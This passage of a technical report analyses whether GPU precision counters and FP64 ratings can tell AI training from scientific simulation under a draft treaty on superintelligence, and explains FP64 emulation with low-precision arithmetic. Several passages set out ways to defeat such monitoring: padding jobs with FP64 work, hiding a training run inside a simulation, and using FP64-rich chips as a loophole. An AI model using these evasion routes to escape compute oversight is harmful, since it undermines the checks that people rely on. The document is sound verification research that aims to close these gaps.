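A total count of low-precision operations is harder to manipulate than a ratio, because adding FP64 work lowers a job's low-precision share but not its number of low-precision operations. The "tensor without FP64" rule is especially easy to defeat, since a background program that kept the FP64 units 1% busy would be enough. A ratio based on true operation counts would be harder to defeat this way. To bring a BF16 job down to 50% low precision, the developer would have to add one FP64 operation for every BF16 operation, and on an A100's tensor units the FP64 work would take 16 times as long as the BF16 work.

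Even an accurate ratio does not measure how large a job is. A student who trains a small network on one A100 for an hour does at most about 10^18 operations in BF16. The job may be 99% low precision, but it is 10,000 times too small for the draft treaty to require approval.

A large simulation can also hide a training run inside the same job. Suppose a job uses all of Perlmutter for 48 hours, spending 46 on an FP64 simulation and two on BF16 training. Training takes only 4% of the time, so the job's averages look like those of a simulation that makes some use of tensor units. But in those two hours the machine can do 1.6 × 10^22 operations, enough to need approval. An inspector could see this from the job's total operations, but not if they had already dismissed the job as physics.

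Totals from different jobs can be added together, so a user who splits a run into pieces can still be checked. With percentages alone, two jobs that are each 60% low precision would look no more suspicious when combined, because the combined figure is still 60% however many operations they contain.

### Training and inference look the same

Neither a ratio nor a total can separate training from inference. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. Running the finished model takes about a third of that, because it needs only the forward pass. So 10^22 operations in BF16 could come from training on 24 billion tokens or from processing 71 billion with the finished model.

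Precision counters cannot show whether chips are running existing AI systems or training new ones. This is a serious limitation for the draft treaty, which allows people to keep using existing models and describes chip monitoring as starting with that distinction.

The upper-bound test is therefore much more useful at a scientific computing centre than at an AI company. Most of Perlmutter's jobs are too small to matter, so an inspector can clear them and focus on the rest. A company that serves a popular chatbot does a huge amount of low-precision arithmetic every day. A thousand H100s with their tensor units 20% busy in FP16 pass 10^22 operations in about 14 hours, so an inspector using the test could clear very little of the company's work, even if it had stopped training.

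## The decline of FP64 hardware in new accelerators

The Perlmutter results all come from one kind of chip, the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Newer chips run FP64 at very different speeds from the A100 and from one another. A threshold for pipe activity, or a rule that classifies whole machines by their FP64 speed, can therefore work for one chip and fail for another.

### FP64 rates by chip

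The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second. These rates exclude "sparse" modes, which skip some zeros and double the advertised speed of certain formats.

| Chip | FP64, ordinary units | FP64, tensor units | BF16 | FP8 | BF16 rate divided by best FP64 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 | none | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 15 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 40 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 63 |
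| NVIDIA B300 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | – | 4,000 | 17,500 | 120 |
| AMD MI300X | 81.7 | 163.4 | 1,300 | 2,610 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 78.6 | 2,500 | 5,030 | 32 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 1,000 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | – | – | – | – |

Most of these rates appear in the makers' own data sheets. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) collects the FP64 rates of NVIDIA's recent chips, and the hardware news site Wccftech reproduces NVIDIA's table for Rubin. The MI300X figures are from Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale* (2025), a white paper that AMD sponsored. The MI430X is not due until 2027, so its FP64 rate is a projection by AMD's engineers. AMD's product page for the chip lists an FP4 rate of 9,200 but no BF16 or FP8 rate.

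AMD acknowledged to reporters that real programs run well below such peaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

NVIDIA's best FP64 rate more than tripled from the A100 to the H100, then fell to 40 trillion operations per second on the B200. The B300 has the same basic architecture as the B200, but its FP64 rate is only about 1.3 trillion, roughly 1/31 of the B200's and 1/15 of the A100's. The rate rises again to 33 trillion on Rubin, the next generation. That is still half the H100's rate with tensor units, although Rubin's FP8 rate is almost nine times the H100's. NVIDIA also lists an emulated FP64 rate of 200 trillion for matrix products on Rubin.

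INT8 has declined along with FP64. Rubin's INT8 rate is 250 trillion operations per second, well under half the A100's 624 trillion. The fastest format an inspector has to allow for was INT8 on the A100 and is FP4 on Rubin, at up to 35,000 trillion operations per second.

### Chip area and the AI market

Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, and a circuit does the same with bits. An FP64 number has 52 fraction bits and an implied leading 1, so its multiplier combines 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs of bits. A BF16 multiplier combines only 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, an FP8 multiplier (in the E4M3 format) 16, and an FP4 multiplier 4. By this count, one FP64 multiplier takes up the space of about 44 BF16 multipliers. The true ratio also depends on the adders, exponent circuits and wiring, and designers can share some parts between formats, but FP64 clearly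 takes up much more chip area.

A chip that trains language models leaves its FP64 circuits idle almost all the time. Removing them makes room for more low-precision units, or for memory and wiring that keep those units supplied with data. Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese centre that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, describes the B300 as a B200 with its tensor units rebalanced towards NVFP4. Even *Precision at Scale*, which argues for native FP64 throughout, lists extra silicon area as the only possible drawback.

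Most buyers now want AI performance. Intersect360 Research surveyed companies outside the giant cloud firms and found 393 with a budget for AI or high-performance computing. Of these, 86% budgeted for both, and only 15 companies budgeted for high-performance computing alone. Companies that had merged the two budgets usually made AI the main focus. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* that AMD launched its newest AI chip in July 2026, but that buyers cannot get its scientific chip until 2027.

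National laboratories are the main exception. Scott Atchley, a technology chief at Oak Ridge, told Intersect360 Research that more than 99% of the laboratory's applications need more than 32-bit precision to get a correct answer. The mixed-precision programs that Kashi and colleagues surveyed at the same laboratory are consistent with this, because a program can need FP64 for a small but essential part of its work. DFT-FE, for example, does only 15% of its operations in FP64, but a laboratory that buys B300s still has to find another way to do them.

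### AMD's MI430X and NVIDIA's Rubin HPC

AMD has responded by splitting its product line. It markets the MI455X for frontier AI and the MI430X for scientific computing and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country runs for itself. According to AMD's specifications, the MI455X performs only 5 trillion FP64 operations per second, a sixteenth of its predecessor's rate. The MI430X should reach 288 trillion, nearly nine times Rubin's native rate.

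That figure could still change. AMD projected "more than 200" trillion in May 2026 and 288 trillion by July. According to *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026), AMD expects the chip to be four to five and a half times as fast as the MI300A, El Capitan's chip, on four scientific benchmarks. AMD measured the older chip but estimated the new one's performance from engineering models. On HPL, the FP64 benchmark behind the TOP500 list, the estimate is 190 trillion operations per second, about 66% of peak.

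NVIDIA announced its own chip for simulation, Rubin HPC, on 16 November 2026 and expects to release it in 2028. It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the ordinary arithmetic units of an NVIDIA GPU, compared with 28,672 on Rubin. NVIDIA has not said how fast the chip will run FP64 (Peddie, *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, 2026; TechSpot, *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*, 2026). If each core did as much FP64 work as a Rubin core, the chip would do about 58 trillion FP64 operations per second, a fifth of the MI430X's projected rate.

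NVIDIA is instead promoting hardware that fetches scattered data faster, so that the cores spend less time waiting. Many simulations are memory-bound and therefore show low activity on precision counters. If the new hardware works as described, the same programs would keep the arithmetic units busier, which could raise those readings.

Supercomputing centres have chosen both paths:

| Machine | Location | Chip |
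|---|---|---|
| Discovery (2028) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | MI430X |
| Alice Recoque | France | MI430X |
| Herder | Germany | MI430X |
| Perlmutter's successor | NERSC, US | Rubin |
| Next-generation system | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Rubin |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US | Rubin |

NVIDIA listed the three Rubin centres in a press release in June 2026. The technology news site TechDefused reports that Mission will have 2,160 Rubin GPUs and Vision 1,298. Mission's GPUs will together have a native FP64 peak of about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly the same as that of the ordinary FP64 units in Perlmutter's 7,168 A100s. In BF16, Mission will be about four times as fast as Perlmutter.

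*AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports AMD's argument that emulated FP64 is a poor fit for many scientific programs. An inspector's more immediate problem is that Discovery and Mission will produce very different readings for the same simulation.

### The same job on different chips

Suppose a simulation does 0.65 trillion FP64 operations per second on each GPU. On a B300 this is half the peak rate, so FP64 pipe activity is about 50%. On a B200 the activity is less than 2%. An inspector who had tested simulations on B300s and classified jobs with at least 10% FP64 activity as physics would misclassify this job on a B200.

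Many simulations run only as fast as the chip's memory can supply data. Matsuoka gives the example of a 7-point stencil, a common calculation that updates each point of a three-dimensional grid using its own value and those of its six neighbours. It does about half an FP64 operation per byte moved. A B300 can move 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for 4 trillion operations, but its FP64 units can do only 1.3 trillion. Arithmetic therefore limits the stencil's speed on this chip, while memory limits it on most others. The B200 has the same memory bandwidth and could run the stencil about three times as fast.

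| Chip | FP64 activity at 0.65 trillion operations per second | FP64 activity of the stencil at its maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1.6% | 10% |
| B300 | 50% | 100% |
| Rubin | 2% | 33% |
| MI455X | 13% | 100% |
| MI430X | 0.2% | 4% |

These figures assume that each maker's counters measure activity in the same way, which is optimistic. On that assumption, the MI430X, the best chip in the table for simulation, shows the least FP64 activity. The 0.2% reading would fall below the 0.5% threshold that Cankur and colleagues used on Perlmutter, so their method would classify the job as not using FP64.

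The opposite error can happen on a B300, where 0.5% activity is only 6.5 billion FP64 operations per second. The chip's BF16 rate is nearly 400,000 times that. A training program could easily do this much FP64 work by accident, for example if a programmer left one minor calculation in 64 bits. The "tensor without FP64" rule, which correctly classified all six NERSC benchmark programs, would then misclassify the run as something other than training.

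The same tensor activity threshold also represents more computation on newer chips. A reading of 0.5% corresponds to about 1.6 trillion operations per second in BF16 on an A100, but 175 trillion in FP4 on Rubin, which is more than half of what an A100 can do in BF16 at full speed. A thousand Rubin GPUs running at 0.5% could complete 3 × 10^22 operations in two days, three times the amount at which the draft treaty on superintelligence requires approval.

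The obvious remedy is to convert activity into operations per second using each chip's peak rate, or to read operation counts directly from chips that provide them. The 0.65 trillion job then gives the same figure on every chip. The stencil still runs at different speeds on different chips, but its total number of FP64 operations stays the same as long as the program does not change.

That proviso may not hold for long. A scientist whose stencil code takes three times as long to run on a B300 has a good reason to rewrite it in FP32, as ocean and weather modellers have already done for other reasons. The job would then no longer show FP64 use, even though it would still be a physics simulation.

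The chip also affects how strongly FP64 work counts as evidence against training. On a B300 the evidence is very strong, because a week of BF16 training would take about 37 years in FP64.

An upper-bound test on a machine built from MI430X chips has to count FP64 operations along with those in the short formats. The chip's projected FP64 rate of 288 trillion operations per second is close to the A100's BF16 rate of 312 trillion, and developers have trained many large models on A100s. Training in FP64 would waste most of the MI430X's capacity and use four times as much memory per number as BF16, but a thousand of these chips could still do 10^22 FP64 operations in under ten hours.

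### Precision in export controls

An inspector could also classify machines instead of jobs, treating those with high FP64 ratings as scientific and the rest as AI. US export controls already rate hardware by precision, and the outcome depends on which format they use.

The oldest of these measures, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), dates from 2006 and counts only operations of 64 bits or more. For each processor in a computer, the exporter multiplies the peak FP64 rate by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and then adds up the results:

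APP = sum of (weight × peak FP64 rate).

APP is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. By 2023, the threshold for controls on whole computers had risen to 70. Not counting host processors, a server with eight B200s scores at least 96 even with the lower weight, while one with eight B300s scores at most about 9 even with the higher weight. The two servers are equally fast in BF16. APP made sense when governments worried mainly about weapons simulations, but it now gives some of the most powerful AI hardware a very low score.

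In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce introduced controls on AI chips that take every format into account. The revised version of October 2023 calls the measure Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The exporter uses the format that gives the highest result. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. The draft treaty on superintelligence measures chips in a similar way.

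The October 2022 rules also define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 × 10^15 FP64 operations per second or 200 × 10^15 FP32 operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). The FP32 alternative has become essential because it would take 20,000 MI455X chips to reach the FP64 limit. Only about 640 would reach the FP32 limit, since each chip does 315 trillion FP32 operations per second.

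All three measures were still part of the regulations at the start of 2026. In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on sales to China, again using TPP as a criterion. It had previously refused licences for the most advanced chips by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, falls within those limits.

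### Whether FP64-rich chips are poor at AI

Applying the TPP formula separately to FP64 and to a short format shows how little one says about the other:

| Chip | Score from FP64 | Score from a short format |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,250 | 5,000 (BF16) |
| H100 | 4,300 | 15,800 (FP8) |
| B300 | 83 | 40,000 (FP8) |
| Rubin | 2,100 | 140,000 (FP8) |
| MI300X | 10,500 | 20,900 (FP8) |
| MI355X | 5,000 | 40,200 (FP8) |
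| MI455X | 320 | 161,000 (FP8) |
| MI430X | 18,400 | 36,800 (FP4) |

Within one generation there is a trade-off. The MI430X's FP4 rate of 9,200 trillion operations per second is less than a quarter of the MI455X's 40,300 trillion, so a company that wanted only to train models would choose the MI455X. But the MI430X is nearly as fast in FP4 as the MI355X, which AMD sells for AI, and on this measure it scores more than twice as high as the H100. It also matches the MI455X in memory capacity and bandwidth. Generating text for a single user is memory-bound, so the two chips might do it at similar speeds.

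An exemption for FP64-rich machines would therefore be a serious loophole. A thousand MI430Xs running at peak FP4 speed could do 10^24 operations in about 30 hours, and the draft treaty bans all training at that level. The owners would not have to hide this use, because AMD describes Discovery as a machine for both large-scale AI training and simulation, and Alice Recoque is also meant for both.

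The US Department of Energy's Lux, which is already running, shows the same overlap. The department is using it for AI-driven research in areas such as fusion and materials, but its MI355X chips are fast enough in FP64 that it entered the November 2026 TOP500 list at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). An inspector who went by its FP64 ranking would take it for a traditional scientific computer.

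A low FP64 rating is more informative. A cluster of 20,000 B300s would have a native FP64 peak of 2.6 × 10^16 operations per second, less than half that of Perlmutter's ordinary units, at many times the cost. Nobody would buy it mainly to run traditional FP64 simulations. But it could still run weather forecasts in FP32, or simulations that build their FP64 results from low-precision operations. The rating is therefore better evidence of why someone bought the machine than of what it is doing on a given day.

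## How FP64 results are built from low-precision arithmetic

A simulation that needs FP64 matrix products can still run well on a chip with few FP64 circuits. Software can split each FP64 number into short pieces, multiply the pieces on the tensor units, and combine the results to reach FP64 accuracy. Xue and colleagues built FP32 products from FP16 ones in much the same way on Huawei's chips. The main methods for FP64 are the two Ozaki schemes, Ozaki-I and Ozaki-II, named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, who published the original with three colleagues in 2012. Both replace one FP64 matrix product with many low-precision products, each of which must be exact.

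### Ozaki-I: slices

Suppose someone needs 1234 × 5678 but has a calculator that can only multiply two-digit numbers. They can cut 1234 into 12 and 34, cut 5678 into 56 and 78, and do four small multiplications:

| Slices | Product | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 56 | 672 | 10,000 | 6,720,000 |
| 12 × 78 | 936 | 100 | 93,600 |
| 34 × 56 | 1,904 | 100 | 190,400 |
| 34 × 78 | 2,652 | 1 | 2,652 |

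The contributions add up to 7,006,652, which is exactly right.

Ozaki-I does this with whole matrices. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, describes three steps:

1. Slicing. Put the numbers in each row of A on a common scale, do the same for each column of B, and cut every number into slices of a few bits. The leading slices of A form one matrix, the next slices form another, and so on.
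2. Computation. Multiply every slice matrix of A by every slice matrix of B on the tensor units.
3. Accumulation. Give each result its weight and add them all up in higher precision.

The slices must be short enough that the individual products and their sums in step 2 are both exact. An INT8 number has a magnitude of at most 128, so the product of two is at most 16,384. Tensor units add INT8 products in a 32-bit integer, which can hold a little over 2 billion. That is enough for about 131,000 products, and few matrices have a larger inner dimension.

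With S slices per number, the scheme needs S² matrix products. A faster version leaves out the products that contribute least and needs only S(S + 1)/2. Skipping 34 × 78 in the decimal example gives a total of 7,004,000, about 0.04% too low.

The number of slices depends on the format. In *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) calculate that S FP8 slices hold at most 5S − 1 bits. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so it needs 11 slices, and multiplying two FP64 matrices takes 121 FP8 products, or 66 in the faster version. FP16 slices can be longer, but they must be shortened as the number of terms in each sum grows. Mukunoki counts 25 FP16 products for an inner dimension of 8 and 81 for one of 16,384.

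INT8 originally needed eight slices, because each slice used one of its eight bits for a sign. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Anders and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's engineers reduced this to seven. For example, two neighbouring slices might represent 123 × 256 + 200. The 200 is too large for a signed INT8 number, which stops at 127, but 124 × 256 − 56 has the same value and fits. Every bit of the lower slice now carries information. With seven slices, the faster version needs 28 products instead of 36.

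### Ozaki-II: remainders

Ozaki-II works with remainders instead of slices. Suppose the task is to multiply the row (12, 5) by the column (9, 13), which gives 12 × 9 + 5 × 13 = 173. Choose three numbers with no common factors, such as 7, 9 and 11. These are the moduli. For each modulus, replace every input by its remainder, do the calculation with the remainders, and take the remainder of the result:

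| Modulus | 12 and 5 become | 9 and 13 become | Sum of products | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 and 5 | 0 and 4 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 and 5 | 9 and 2 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 8 |

According to the Chinese remainder theorem, only one whole number from 0 to 692 has the remainders 5, 2 and 8, because 7 × 9 × 11 = 693. To find it, multiply the three remainders by 99, 154 and 441. Each of these leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by its own modulus and 0 when divided by the other two. This gives

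5 × 99 + 2 × 154 + 8 × 441 = 4,331,

and dividing 4,331 by 693 leaves 173.

The number 866, which is 173 + 693, has the same three remainders as 173, so the product of the moduli must exceed the range of possible answers.

For FP64 matrices, the scheme first multiplies each row of A and each column of B by a power of two and drops the fractions, leaving whole numbers of about 53 bits. It then computes one matrix product per modulus, recovers the large whole-number results, and reverses the scaling. Doubling the number of bits roughly doubles the number of products in this scheme but roughly quadruples it in Ozaki-I.

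INT8 suits this scheme because it can hold every remainder for a modulus of up to 256. Uchino and colleagues use moduli such as 256, 255, 253 and 251, and need at least 14 to cover the product of two 53-bit numbers. Long sums need slightly more moduli. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, show that an inner dimension of 16,384 takes 16 INT8 products, because the answer can have about 2^121 different values and 15 remainders of 8 bits can distinguish only 2^120.

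FP8 is more awkward. The version with 3 fraction bits can represent every whole number only from −16 to 16, which limits the moduli to 32, and there are too few of those without common factors. Uchino and colleagues therefore use larger moduli and store each remainder as two FP8 numbers, much as 34 consists of the digits 3 and 4. Multiplying two such pairs would normally take four products, but Karatsuba's method needs only three. For 34 × 78, these are

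3 × 7 = 21, 4 × 8 = 32 and (3 + 4) × (7 + 8) = 105.

The middle term is 105 − 21 − 32 = 52, so the answer is 2,100 + 520 + 32 = 2,652. With 12 moduli, the scheme takes 36 FP8 products, plus one more in a mode that chooses the scaling more carefully. Mazumder and colleagues reduced the total to 30 for an inner dimension of 16,384 by using 15 moduli that need one product each and 5 that need three each.

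Uchino and colleagues rejected FP4 because it cannot hold sums such as 3 + 4 exactly. They expected FP4 to be worthwhile only if it ran more than three times as fast as FP8. A few months later, Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*. Doubling the FP4 values gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 and their negatives. Every whole number is one of these plus a multiple of 13. For example, 5 is not on the list, but it equals 13 − 8, so two FP4 numbers can represent it, one for the multiple of 13 and one for the −8. This version takes 75 products with 19 moduli. Mazumder and colleagues reduced the count to 59 and proved that no scheme of this type can use fewer for that inner dimension with moduli in a wide range.

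| Format | Products in Ozaki-I | Products in Ozaki-II |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 28 to 64 | 14 to 17 |
| FP8 | 66 to 121 | 30 to 43 |
| FP4 | 225 | 59 to 75 |

The ranges cover faster and more accurate versions, different inner dimensions, and older and newer methods.

### The cut in INT8 speed

INT8 needs by far the fewest products, so it was the obvious choice while chips ran it as fast as FP8. NVIDIA then drastically cut its INT8 hardware. Mukunoki explains that designers can save chip area by concentrating on FP8, which can handle both training and inference, while INT8 works well for inference but poorly for training.

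The table shows the effect in trillions of operations per second, using peak rates that Uchino and colleagues collected. The GB200 and GB300 combine NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs with a host processor. The last three rows show upper limits on the speed of emulated FP64, calculated by dividing the peak rates by the smallest number of products for an inner dimension of 16,384.

| | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
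|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 peak | 5,000 | 166 | 250 |
| FP8 peak | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| FP4 peak | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Limit with 16 INT8 products | 313 | 10 | 16 |
| Limit with 30 FP8 products | 167 | 167 | 583 |
| Limit with 59 FP4 products | 169 | 254 | 593 |

On the GB200, emulating FP64 with INT8 is nearly twice as fast as with the alternatives. On the GB300, INT8 emulation is limited to 10 trillion FP64 operations per second, about a quarter of the GB200's native FP64 rate. On Rubin, FP4 and FP8 emulation are almost equally fast, because FP4 runs twice as fast but needs about twice as many products. AMD's MI355X still runs INT8 as fast as FP8, so INT8 remains the better choice on that chip.

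### How cuBLAS chooses the number of slices

Many simulation programs use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, for matrix products. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes the library's first release with FP64 emulation, which used Ozaki-I on the INT8 tensor units. The library has to adjust the number of slices to the input, because a fixed number can fail badly on some inputs.

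The correct dot product of the row (2^60, 1) and the column (2^−60, 1) is 1 + 1 = 2. If the entries of each vector share a scale that keeps 53 bits of the largest one, the 1 in the row and the 2^−60 in the column both become zero. Each product then contains a zero, so the emulated answer is 0.

cuBLAS avoids this by looking at the exponents first. As Schwarz and colleagues explain, it calculates

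extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among the products + 1.

Here both products have an exponent of 0, so the formula gives 60 + 0 − 0 + 1 = 61 extra bits. Adding the usual 53 gives 114 bits, or 15 slices instead of 7. If the column is (1, 2^−60) instead, the largest product is 2^60 and the formula gives only 1 extra bit. Seven slices are then enough, because the numbers that are lost contribute almost nothing to the answer.

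cuBLAS must find the largest such result over every pairing of a row with a column. Calculating it exactly would take too long, so the library divides the rows and columns into blocks and uses only the largest and smallest exponents in each block. This shortcut may overestimate the number of slices needed but never underestimates it.

FP64 numbers can differ so much in size that preserving all of them would take about 2,100 bits, or more than 260 slices. cuBLAS runs the product in native FP64 when emulation would need too many slices or when the matrices are too small for emulation to save time. It also checks for infinities and invalid values. These checks and decisions happen automatically on the GPU and add less than 10% to the running time. The system kept FP64 accuracy when NVIDIA's engineers ran tests that other researchers had designed to expose inaccurate matrix routines.

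Falling back is much more costly on a GB300 than on a GB200, because the GB300's native FP64 is so much slower.

The accuracy guarantee also has limits. Schwarz and colleagues claim the same precision as native FP64 when all the terms of a sum have the same sign. When large positive and negative terms cancel, either emulated or native FP64 can be more accurate. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* also lists a software fault that could produce wrong results in emulated matrix products with certain memory layouts. The fault was in the library from that first release until NVIDIA fixed it in a patch to version 13.4 Update 1.

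Users can override the number of bits that cuBLAS chooses automatically. For some materials-science programs, the automatic setting called for more than 55 bits, but fixing the number at 55 gave equally good final results in less time.

In November 2026 NVIDIA added two algorithms to cuBLAS, Ozaki-II and 2M. Ozaki-II runs twice as fast on a GB200 as the library's Ozaki-I. The 2M algorithm multiplies matrices of complex numbers, which are common in quantum physics. Multiplying a + bi by c + di normally takes four real products (ac, bd, ad and bc), but 2M needs only two. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 2M multiplies complex matrices five times as fast as native FP64 on a GB200. Programs that already use cuBLAS can benefit from either algorithm without code changes.

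NVIDIA says the new algorithms run on integer tensor units, but it reports up to 175 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second on Rubin, more than ten times what 16 INT8 products would allow at the chip's listed INT8 rate. The likely explanation is TI16, a new number format on Rubin that NVIDIA introduced with a matching tensor instruction to speed up both Ozaki schemes. The move from INT8 to FP8 and FP4 may therefore be less complete than the published INT8 rates suggest.

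### FP32 from nine BF16 products

Emulating FP32 is simpler than emulating FP64. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits, counting the implied leading 1, and a BF16 number has 8, so an FP32 number can be written as the sum of three BF16 numbers. For example, 257 needs 9 significant bits, one too many for BF16, so it is split into 256 + 1. Multiplying two FP32 numbers then takes 3 × 3 = 9 BF16 products, one for each pair of parts.

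Bayraktar (2025) says in a talk on NVIDIA's emulation methods that the company released this technique, BF16x9, with CUDA 12.9 for its Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32, so the same nine products work for all ordinary FP32 values, and the library does not have to inspect the data first.

On a GB200, the peak BF16 rate of 2,500 trillion operations per second divided by nine is 278 trillion, about 3.5 times the native FP32 rate of 80 trillion. NVIDIA measured a 2.4-times speedup with BF16x9 for the matrix products in ecTrans, a library that ECMWF's forecasting system uses to convert weather data between two mathematical representations. After real weather data was converted back and forth 1,000 times, the errors with BF16x9 were no larger than with native FP32, while those with TF32 were much larger.

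BF16 can also be used to emulate FP64, though less accurately. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) does this on the matrix units of Intel processors. Mazumder and colleagues point out that this method always uses six slices for FP64 and so is less accurate than the Ozaki scheme. Six BF16 numbers have 48 significant bits in total, five fewer than one FP64 number.

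### Measured speeds

The broadest comparison comes from AMD, in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026). Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues multiplied square matrices on three chips, using an open-source version of Ozaki-II with 16 moduli for INT8 and 12 for FP8. The speeds are in trillions of FP64 operations per second, counting each emulated FP64 operation once.

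| Rows | MI355X, native | MI355X, INT8 | B200, native | B200, INT8 | GB300, native | GB300, INT8 | GB300, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 66 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 8 | 31 |
| 16,384 | 69 | 124 | 36 | 131 | 1.1 | 9 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 9 | 74 |

Emulation is slower than native FP64 for small matrices on the MI355X and B200. The time needed to convert the inputs and reassemble the results grows with the square of the number of rows, while the time needed for the multiplications grows with the cube, so this overhead becomes a smaller share of the total as the matrices grow.

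In the table, FP8 emulation on the GB300 is up to 67 times as fast as native FP64. With 10 moduli instead of 12, which leaves a smaller margin of accuracy, it is up to 80 times as fast. These ratios are high mostly because the chip's native FP64 is slow. The emulated speed of 74 trillion operations per second is only about twice the B200's native speed and slightly more than the MI355X's.

The largest reported gain also comes from this chip family. Mazumder and colleagues multiplied matrices of 8,192 to 32,768 rows on three NVIDIA GPUs, and their FP4 method ran up to 83 times as fast as native FP64 on a B300. If native FP64 ran at about 1.1 trillion operations per second, as on the GB300, the FP4 method reached roughly 90 trillion. cuBLAS exceeds that rate with INT8 on a GB200.

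On the same B300, cuBLAS was nearly as fast as the ETH methods. With 55 bits, it multiplied matrices of 16,384 rows in 108 to 134 milliseconds, or 66 to 81 trillion operations per second. At the listed INT8 rate, 28 products would have limited it to about 6 trillion operations per second. The library was evidently also using something faster than ordinary INT8, so an inspector may not see cuBLAS emulation as INT8 work.

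Other measurements fit the same pattern of large gains where native FP64 is slow and modest ones where it is fast:

| Test | Chip | Method | Speed relative to native FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues | GB200 | INT8, Ozaki-I | up to 2.3 |
| Schwarz and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 | INT8, Ozaki-I | up to 13.2 |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | GB200 | cuBLAS, Ozaki-II | 3.9 |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | Rubin | cuBLAS, Ozaki-II | 5.5 |
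| Uchino and colleagues | B200 | FP8, Ozaki-II | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Hayashi and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 | FP4, Ozaki-II | 5.8 to 8.2 |

The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server GPU, has a native FP64 rate of about 2 trillion operations per second. Uchino and colleagues' figures are for matrix products with 16,384 rows and columns and various inner dimensions.

NVIDIA promotes emulation and AMD is about to sell a chip with a very high native FP64 rate, so both have a commercial interest in these results. But their figures for large matrices are close. NVIDIA reports up to 147 trillion operations per second on a GB200, and AMD's engineers measured 131 trillion on the slightly slower B200 with different software.

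Well-written emulation software can keep the tensor units almost as busy as any AI program does. *EmuGEMM* (2026) reports an Ozaki implementation that sustained 3,654 trillion INT8 operations per second on a B200, 81% of the chip's peak. The implementation gains speed by combining steps that other versions run separately, which reduces memory traffic.

Memory limits the size of the matrices that can be multiplied by emulation. Two matrices of 40,960 rows and their product occupy about 37.5 gigabytes in FP64. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that INT8 emulation with 16 moduli needs another 83 gigabytes of working space, and FP8 needs even more. The B200 ran out of memory at this size. Performance also drops when matrix dimensions do not match the tensor units' block sizes. Going from 4,096 rows to 4,097 can slow emulation on the MI355X by more than 25%, compared with less than 5% for native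 FP64.

### Projected speeds

Several widely quoted figures for emulated FP64 are projections from peak rates. Matsuoka's *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) gives a ceiling of 135 trillion FP64 operations per second for FP8 emulation on the GB300, which is the FP8 peak of 5,000 trillion divided by the 37 products the emulation needs. The same division gives 473 trillion for Rubin. *Ozaki 2.5* describes its rates as model outputs and proposes tests that could disprove them.

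| Chip | Emulated FP64, trillions of operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 74 | Measured by AMD's engineers with FP8 |
| GB300 | 135 | Projected ceiling for 37 FP8 products |
| Rubin | 175 | Reported by NVIDIA for cuBLAS |
| Rubin | 200 | NVIDIA's published peak for emulation |
| Rubin | 473 | Projected ceiling for 37 FP8 products |

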